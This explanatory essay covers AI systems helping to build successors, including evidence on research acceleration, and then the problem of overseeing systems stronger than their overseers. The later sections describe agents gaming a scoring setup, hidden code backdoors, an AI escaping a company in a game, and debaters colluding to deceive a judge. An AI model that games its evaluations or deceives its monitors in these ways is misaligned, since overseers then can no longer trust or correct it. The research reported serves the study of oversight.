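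Yampolskiy's argument from length is much stronger. A chess program can fully explain a queen sacrifice, he writes, by showing that it forces mate in 12. The same kind of explanation exists for a mate in 549 and is perfectly accurate, but it has to cover Black's alternatives at every turn, so nobody could take it all in. The table fits his prediction exactly, but people seldom need complete accuracy. The advice about driving the king to the edge doesn't give the fastest win, but it explains enough to win every time.

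Yampolskiy notes that a machine could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but argues that it would then often miss the best one. With a king and queen, this would delay the win by a few moves. In a harder ending, the machine could fail to win, so how much people give up by insisting on an explanation varies from case to case.

### Understanding with a deadline

Yampolskiy's view is closer to Deutsch's than his title suggests. He writes that people and superintelligent machines are in practice not in the same class, "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are". Deutsch says that computers and pencils can make up for a lack of speed and memory. Both could accept that a person with unlimited time and paper could reproduce the table, and that no person can do it in an afternoon. They disagree mainly about which of these facts matters.

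That depends on whether there is a deadline. An explanation that arrives in thirty years is still worth having for a mathematician, but it was no use to the player with Black in 1984. Wiener's assurance that understanding will come sooner or later is likewise no use to someone who has to stop a machine today. Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. If the table is deep, a player has no shortcut for rebuilding it from the rules of chess during a game, so someone must have done the work beforehand.

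Chess organisations have had to decide what to do with results that nobody can explain. In over-the-board play, either player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. When tables revealed wins that take longer, the international federation extended the limit for certain endings, including six that were given 75 moves in 1988. In 1992 it restored the fifty-move limit for all endings. A seven-piece win that needs 517 moves to reach a capture is therefore a draw in an over-the-board tournament if the defender claims it. By contrast, correspondence players, who have days for each move, have been able since 2020 to claim a win from a seven-piece table however many moves it would take, without showing that they know how to win.

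## AI systems that help build better AI systems

A computer uses each endgame table to build the next, larger one, but the tables don't improve the program that people wrote to build them. By contrast, an AI system that improves the methods for making AI systems could start a chain of improvements, because its successor may be even better at improving those methods. The maker of each new system would then be partly or wholly a machine, and how far the chain goes would depend on how much each system improves the next.

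### Von Neumann's threshold

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design early electronic computers, asked whether a machine can build another more complicated than itself. Experience suggested that it could not, since factories are far more complicated than the goods they make. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes the contrast he wanted to explain, between manufactured things, whose complexity can only decline from maker to product, and living things, whose complexity seems able to grow without limit. The decline also seemed to make sense in theory, because a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and the equipment to carry out that description, so it ought to be the more complicated of the two.

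Von Neumann concluded that this is true only below a certain threshold of complexity. Above it, a machine can build others that are as complicated as itself or more so. His argument, which appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), uses a machine with three units and a tape:

- The constructor reads a description on the tape and builds whatever it describes from a stock of parts.
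- The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
- The controller runs the other two, puts the new tape into the new machine and switches it on.

If the tape describes these three units, they build a second set of the same units with its own tape. *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann's machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as a pattern to copy, so the tape never has to describe itself. This avoids an infinite regress, in which a machine that contained a complete picture of itself would also need a picture of the picture, and so on.

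If the tape also describes a fourth unit, such as a calculator, a machine without a calculator builds a machine that has one, and the offspring can pass the calculator on. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later formalized the idea of a threshold mathematically. It ranks machines by their ability to generate others and proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring, but that above a certain rank a line of machines can avoid this decline.

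The construction refutes the idea that a machine can only build something simpler than itself, but it does not explain where the longer description comes from. Random changes to the tape could produce one, and the offspring would inherit them. But most random changes do harm, so something must select the few good ones, as Ashby argued about problem solving in general. A more complicated machine is also not always more capable, since a part can be added without improving performance, such as a second steering wheel in a car.

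### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, moved the argument from complexity to intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
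2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two and is a good reason to expect at least one round of improvement. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people could design, and it designs better than they do, it should be able to improve on itself.

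But Good compared the machine with "any man", one at a time, whereas thousands of researchers will design it, using laboratories, computers and decades of published work. A machine could be a better designer than each of them and still be worse than all of them together, just as a chess model can beat every player it learned from without beating them as a team. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, if there is enough hardware. The fourth step is weaker still, because Good's definition doesn't determine how big each improvement will be.

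### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied this missing premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that people will eventually build AI as intelligent as they are, that more intelligent AI will follow, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that no obstacle, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents it.

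The last step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In symbols, if Iₙ is the intelligence of the nth machine, there is some ratio r greater than 1 such that

Iₙ₊₁ / Iₙ ≥ r

for every n. It follows that Iₙ is at least rⁿ times the starting level, which grows past any limit. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers answered that the argument works for any measurable ability that helps to produce more of itself, provided that the other abilities people care about increase along with it.

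The conclusion is very sensitive to the premise. Suppose the first new generation is 10% better than the original machine. The later improvements might stay at 10%, shrink to a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, or halve every time. Taking the original machine's ability as 1, the results are:

| Generations | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … |
|---|---|---|---|
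| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.67 | 1.21 |

With constant improvements, the hundredth machine is nearly 14,000 times as capable as the original. With halving improvements, no machine ever becomes more than about 21% more capable than the original. In the middle column, ability grows without limit but takes about 620 generations to double. Diminishing returns can therefore either cap ability or make its growth too slow to count as an explosion.

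Timing matters as well. Suppose improvements stay at 10%, the first takes a year, and each machine works faster in proportion to its ability. The total time for any number of generations is then less than

1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … = 11 years

Suppose an AI system takes a year to build its successor, and each generation works 10% faster than the one before. If every improvement takes the same amount of work, infinitely many generations would in theory fit into eleven years. But if each improvement takes 10% more work than the last, every generation takes a full year, and the systems' working speed grows exponentially at 10% a year.

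### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that improvements become harder to find. One of his examples comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study of research in several industries by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

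The example supports both sides. Each researcher achieved much less than before, but chips improved as fast as ever because the number of researchers grew by roughly 7% a year. Chalmers's opponents can argue that machines will also achieve less as the research gets harder. His supporters can reply that a company can increase its number of AI programs doing research much faster than 7% a year, by copying them. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research, which cannot be determined from definitions.

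Chalmers had considered diminishing returns and thought increasing returns more likely. He observed that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to an enormous difference in what they designed. This is weak evidence, because many basic discoveries about computers had yet to be made when Turing was working, and even a slightly cleverer Turing would find fewer of them today.

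Thorstad's other main objection is that one slow stage can hold up a whole process. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a similar case in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. When coding is half of a researcher's work, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.8. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the speed. Readers raised this case in response to an analysis of AI coding by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One of them added that quick coding lets a team test more ideas without making it any better at thinking of good ones.

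Hardware and experiments are the most likely bottlenecks in AI research. Faster thinking doesn't shorten a three-month training run, and a new chip factory takes years to build. The usual reply is that researchers with more time to think can partly compensate by designing smaller experiments, skipping unpromising ones and learning more from each. This eases the bottleneck but probably doesn't remove it, because some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers can find out only by training a large model.

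Chollet also argued that science already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries, yet by his account a rapidly growing scientific effort has produced only steady progress. This is a good reason not to assume that every feedback loop leads to accelerating progress. But scientists' brains have hardly changed in that time, so the history of science does not show what would happen if each generation of researchers were more capable than the last.

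### AlphaEvolve speeds up its own models' training

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by search. It runs on the company's Gemini language models, and one of the programs it improved helps to train them. Alexander Novikov and colleagues described how it works in *AlphaEvolve* (2025):

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any new version.
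2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from its database and sends them to a Gemini model with their scores.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. Computers run the new version and score it, starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail quickly.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising versions in the database and repeats the process from step 2.

The searches that designed circuits and radio chips also proposed changes, tested them and kept the ones that worked. Thompson's program flipped bits at random, whereas a language model has learned from a great deal of human code and can suggest changes that a programmer might try.

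The program that helps train Gemini is used in multiplying large grids of numbers, which is much of the work of training. A grid is too big for a chip's fastest memory, so the software cuts it into blocks. The best block size depends on the grid's shape, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, using half of a collection of real grid shapes for the search and the other half to check the result. The score was the running time on real hardware. It was hard to cheat because block size affects how fast the multiplication runs but doesn't change the answer, apart from rounding.

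AlphaEvolve's new rule made the operation 23% faster on average than the expert engineers' rule did. It also cut total training time by 1% for Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. AlphaEvolve found the rule in days, while engineers would have needed months.

Making a step 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of the total training time, the step took up only about a twentieth of the total, so cutting its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%. Doubling the speed of training would take about 70 successive improvements of 1%, and once there was little time left to save in this step, the rest would have to come from elsewhere. Cheaper training doesn't by itself make the trained model more intelligent, although the company can use the time saved for more training. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each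 round of this feedback takes months.

People kept much of the control. They chose the target and the score, and the result was ordinary code that an engineer could read. AlphaEvolve also found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power. The engineers preferred this rule to a neural network partly because they could understand and debug it.

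### How much of a researcher's job AI can do

By late 2026, AI systems could do much longer research tasks on their own. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization, the kind of work that AlphaEvolve does, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

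The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR estimates the length of each task from how long people take, but few people tried some of the tasks and nobody completed others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would be 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

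Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. In one test, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Both weaknesses matter for building successors. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, and AlphaEvolve left that step to people. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so judgement may improve more slowly than coding, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

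### Is research getting faster?

AI systems can do research tasks without speeding up research, since the extra work may go into unimportant projects or wait for experiments. The most direct attempt to measure their effect on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

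METR's main measure combined many test scores into a single index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Analysing the data in different ways gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement very uncertain.

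If that is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than a factor of two suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power. Suppose methods used to supply 60 points of every 100 points of progress, and computing power the other 40. To reach 200 points with computing power growing as before, methods must supply 160, about 2.7 times as much. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

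√(labour × computing power for experiments)

and a 2.7-fold increase with the same computing power needs 2.7² ≈ 7 times as much labour.

Cotra's own range was four to nine times, but she raised her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. The agreement is only weak support, since METR (2026) had criticised the company's earlier use of a staff survey, partly because people find such effects hard to estimate. Still, the calculation shows how progress could double in speed even if the critics are right about bottlenecks and diminishing returns, because AI may be supplying the extra labour needed to overcome them.

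Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reported no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which bears directly on Thorstad's objections. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

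Another, simpler explanation for the faster scores is training that rewards long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this training. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and the blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic simply got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports this explanation for the 2024 speedup. It found that the best scores on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and AI could do far less research then than it can now.

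METR's figures are compatible with this explanation. The speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, and it accepted that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But it claims that AI now explains most of why the faster pace continues. Another year of scores would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a one-time change in training methods should raise the pace once, while help from steadily better AI should keep raising it.

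In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal measure of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

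The two statements can both be true. AI may do a large share of the work without speeding up overall progress, if the company would otherwise have needed more engineers to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about newer models. The October finding is the stronger evidence about speed because it rests on a measured trend. It also shows that a company can hand over most of its coding to AI before its overall progress measurably speeds up.

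### What a falling loss shows

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its language models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources spent on training, would suggest a slowdown.

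The cause of the change is not clear from the record. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research almost at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research, and the loss began to fall quickly at about that time. On this account, the drop comes mostly from a backlog of research and should slow once OpenAI has used it up. The rate for 2026 is also based on less than a year and only a few models.

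Loss is an incomplete measure of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, mostly because of later training that rewarded correct answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke sharply from its trend but two general indexes of ability did not. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long answer, which loss does not measure, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI tested its models on only a small sample of text, so the measurement could account for part of the pattern.

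In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than most outsiders had estimated. This is evidence against the view that progress requires ever larger training runs. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for research, since people and machines need it to test new algorithms. A hardware shortage could therefore slow a company even if it already has as many ideas as it can test.

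"Better algorithms" can include better training text as well as better model designs and training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the computing power that Kaplan mentions, so the proportions may differ in leading models. If they hold, an AI that is good only at inventing model designs would miss the larger source of improvement, which is finding or writing better training text.

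### Helping to build a successor and building one alone

AI helps to build stronger AI. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain is a small, well-measured example, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is much larger and less certain. None of this evidence shows an AI system producing a stronger successor without people. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, according to Decrypt. OpenAI's researchers were still doing part of the work themselves in September, when they got 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

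Machines have long improved without people in a narrow sense, using learning methods that people fixed in advance. Samuel's Alpha produced better versions of itself by playing Beta, and AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days without human intervention. To produce a successor without people, an AI system would also have to change the learning method, choose what to test, judge whether the new model is better on criteria that matter, and obtain the hardware to train it.

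Whether AI helps researchers or works alone affects the speed of research as well as who is in charge. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, and nothing can go ahead without it, research can become at most ten times as fast; if they must do a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. The few tasks that AI cannot do therefore limit the speed much more than their share of the work would suggest, and METR's tests suggest that these tasks may involve judgement. Even a tenfold speed-up would be enormous, and METR criticised Anthropic in an earlier review for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI automates all of it.

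Forecasts mostly extend recent trends. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. The trends may well continue, but so far they cover only about one year of faster progress. Improvements that stay at 10% per generation and improvements that start at 10% and halve each time give the same result after one generation, so it will take several more generations of models to tell them apart. Kaplan thinks developers should decide what to allow before the answer is known. He writes that people must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight while they remain unsure how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

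## Controlling a system that outperforms its overseers

People can lose control of a machine that has no intelligence. On 1 August 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The program was ordinary code that did not learn or plan, and Knight's engineers could have worked out what it was doing if they had had time.

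### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The program filled customers' orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, it sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought them all. An old feature called Power Peg had done this before, using a counter to track when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep buying or selling after it had filled the order, if it ran.

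In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last. No second person checked the work, because Knight did not require it. When trading opened on 1 August, those seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg.

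While handling 212 customer orders, the faulty code sent out millions of orders, which led to four million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had also mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of shares. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading.

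Knight had received a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the program and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

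The engineers then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started to run Power Peg as well.

Wiener had warned that people react too slowly to correct a fast machine, and Knight also resembled Wiener's patient who can move but cannot feel where his limbs are. The firm could have disconnected from the market at any moment, but at first it didn't know that it needed to, and then it didn't know what to change. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first under a rule on market access. The SEC wrote in its order that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

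Knight's engineers could tell whether a result was correct just by comparing the orders going out with the orders coming in. Someone overseeing a system that is better than they are at its task may be unable to tell a good result from a bad one, however much time they have.

### Knowing who will win but not how

If you could predict every move a grandmaster would make, you could play those moves yourself and be as good as she is. So if she is much better than you, you cannot predict all of her moves, though you can still be almost certain that she will beat you.

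Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, drew a general rule from this and named it Vinge's principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge had found it impossible to write a realistic character far more intelligent than himself. According to the principle, anyone who builds an agent more capable than they are will usually have to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do. The rule does not apply to machines such as calculators, which outperform their makers only in speed.

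The grandmaster's opponent is confident about the result only because he knows what she is trying to do. If he did not know whether she was playing ordinary chess or a version in which the aim is to lose all your pieces, he could infer from her skill that she would probably succeed, but not at what. Similarly, overseers can't check every step a capable system takes, and don't have to, but they need good evidence about what it is aiming at. Evidence that the system is capable is no substitute, because greater ability makes the outcome worse if the aim is wrong.

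Overseers can get such evidence in two broad ways. They can try to give the system the right aim in training, even though their judgement is worse than the system's, or they can check its results using a method that works even when they could not have produced those results.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. This works as long as the people can tell which answers are good. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, tried to find out what would happen when they can't. The researchers replaced the people with a weak model and the superhuman model with a stronger one, and measured accuracy three times:

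1. They trained a small model on correct answers. Call its accuracy W.
2. The small model labelled new examples, making its usual mistakes, and the researchers trained a large model on those labels. Call the large model's accuracy S.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Call this C.

The measure of success is the share of the gap that the large model recovers:

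(S − W) / (C − W)

Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large one could score 90%. If the large one scores 75% after learning from the small one, it has recovered half of the gap. A gap recovery of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small one.

A pupil can outperform such a teacher because it may already be able to do the task. Suppose a native English speaker gets a list of sentences that a beginner has marked as correct or incorrect, with a quarter of the marks wrong. She soon sees that the marks are about grammar and can then rely on her own knowledge of it, so scattered mistakes do little harm. Consistent mistakes, however, can look like part of the task. If the beginner marks every sentence containing "whom" as an error, the native speaker may conclude that the exercise has a rule against "whom" and follow it.

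The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. On chess puzzles, the recovered share was close to zero with the weakest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and pupil were closer in ability. When the task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, the pupil usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This last result is the most discouraging of the three because the task is the closest to real oversight, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

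To improve on plain training, the researchers also tried rewarding the pupil for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. This raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest teacher trained the largest pupil. In chess, training in stages helped, with each model teaching a slightly stronger one. Neither method worked on every task, and training in stages didn't help with the chatbot task.

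When the pupil was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training, as it started to learn the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap. But the researchers could identify that moment only by using the correct answers, which an overseer of a superhuman system will not have. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It traces the main limits to the training objective and the teacher, which has to do well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

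Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their test may be easier than the real problem. First, GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it was already familiar with the right answers to human tasks. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. Second, a future model will probably be very good at predicting people, so it may easily learn to give the answer a human judge would give instead of the true one. GPT-4 had no special knowledge of how a small model goes wrong.

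The best score since then came from AI systems doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for better training methods, using two small open models as teacher and pupil. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000.

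Some of the agents' methods are easy to follow. One discards the half of the training examples where the teacher's label fits worst with how the pupil already groups similar examples. This method recovered 75%. Another, which recovered 78%, estimates which kinds of cases the teacher tends to get wrong and relies less on its labels for them.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence about overseeing superhuman systems than it seems. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score based on the correct answers. Nobody will be able to provide such a score for questions that people cannot answer. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but the second one that Wen and colleagues tried failed on programming. When they applied one of the leading methods to a much larger production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small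 to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they drew out the model's own opinions badly and that a better attempt might succeed.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers did not expect. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it could score well without using the teacher. In programming, the agents worked out which model had written each solution and which of those models tended to be right. Limiting the number of submissions did not stop this unless the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers caught the cheating because they could read the agents' methods, and they removed both subjects from the search.

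A teacher can also help without giving any answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model write criticisms, which the stronger model uses to revise its work. A critic only has to suggest a useful direction, not solve the problem or decide who is right, just as an editor can improve a physics textbook without being a physicist. The criticisms improved strong models on tests of reasoning and alignment. The results depended heavily on the quality of the criticisms, so the method filters out poor ones before training on the rest. The filter still needs some way to recognise a misleading criticism, so the original difficulty remains on a smaller scale.

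### Checking an answer you could not have found

Ana is colour-blind, and Ben tells her that one of two balls is red and the other green, though they look identical to her. To test him, she puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ben then has to say whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ana can be confident that the balls differ, even though she still cannot see the difference.

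In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful prover that it does not trust, and the prover cannot know the next question in advance. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that it works for every question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. That includes who wins a board game, provided the number of moves has a reasonable limit. A checker could therefore become practically certain that White wins from a given position without following the winning moves, and a dishonest prover, however intelligent, could fool it only by extraordinary luck.

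This is about as good a guarantee as an overseer could hope for, but the prover may need an impossible amount of computing time. The method also works only for questions with an exact mathematical form, such as whether a formal proof is valid, which a program can check. It doesn't work for questions like "Will this plan make people better off?"

Debate is an attempt to apply the idea to ordinary language. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI models should argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The judge may be unable to assess a long argument, but the opposing model can point to its weakest step, which may be simple enough to judge. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

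Early experiments gave it some support. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes studies from 2023 and 2024 by Khan, Kenton, Michael and their colleagues, which found that judges can become more accurate by listening to stronger models. Those studies tested only a few models. In the type of experiment that Kenton's team ran, the debaters could also read an article that the judge could not see. The debaters therefore had more information than the judge but were not necessarily more intelligent, whereas a superhuman debater would have both advantages.

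Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had models of many strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat oversight. They gave every model a separate rating for each role, using the system that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

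With equal ratings this is 50%, and at a disadvantage of 400 points it is 1/11, or about 9%. They then compared these ratings with a measure of general ability, the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. From this they calculated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Overseer's chance |
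|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept the wrong side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five villagers, who vote on whom to expel | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from an AI company in a story told by another model | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do best, but at this gap the judge is right barely more often than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability, while debaters did not win more often. Supporters of debate would hope for this, since each debater's skill at persuasion should cancel the other's. That reasoning assumes the debaters oppose each other, and two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

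These percentages already allow for the overseers' best use of assistants. Instead of facing a much stronger system directly, an overseer can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Whether a chain helps depends on who has the advantage when both sides are equally able. Suppose the system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to the rating in the game. In one version of the game neither side has an advantage between equals, and in the other the overseer is 600 points ahead. The formula gives these chances of success:

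| Steps | Even game | Game that favours the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 65% |

Extra steps only add chances to fail in the even game, but in the other game, four steps nearly triple the chance of success. Finding tasks in which checking is easier than deceiving therefore matters more than adding levels of checkers.

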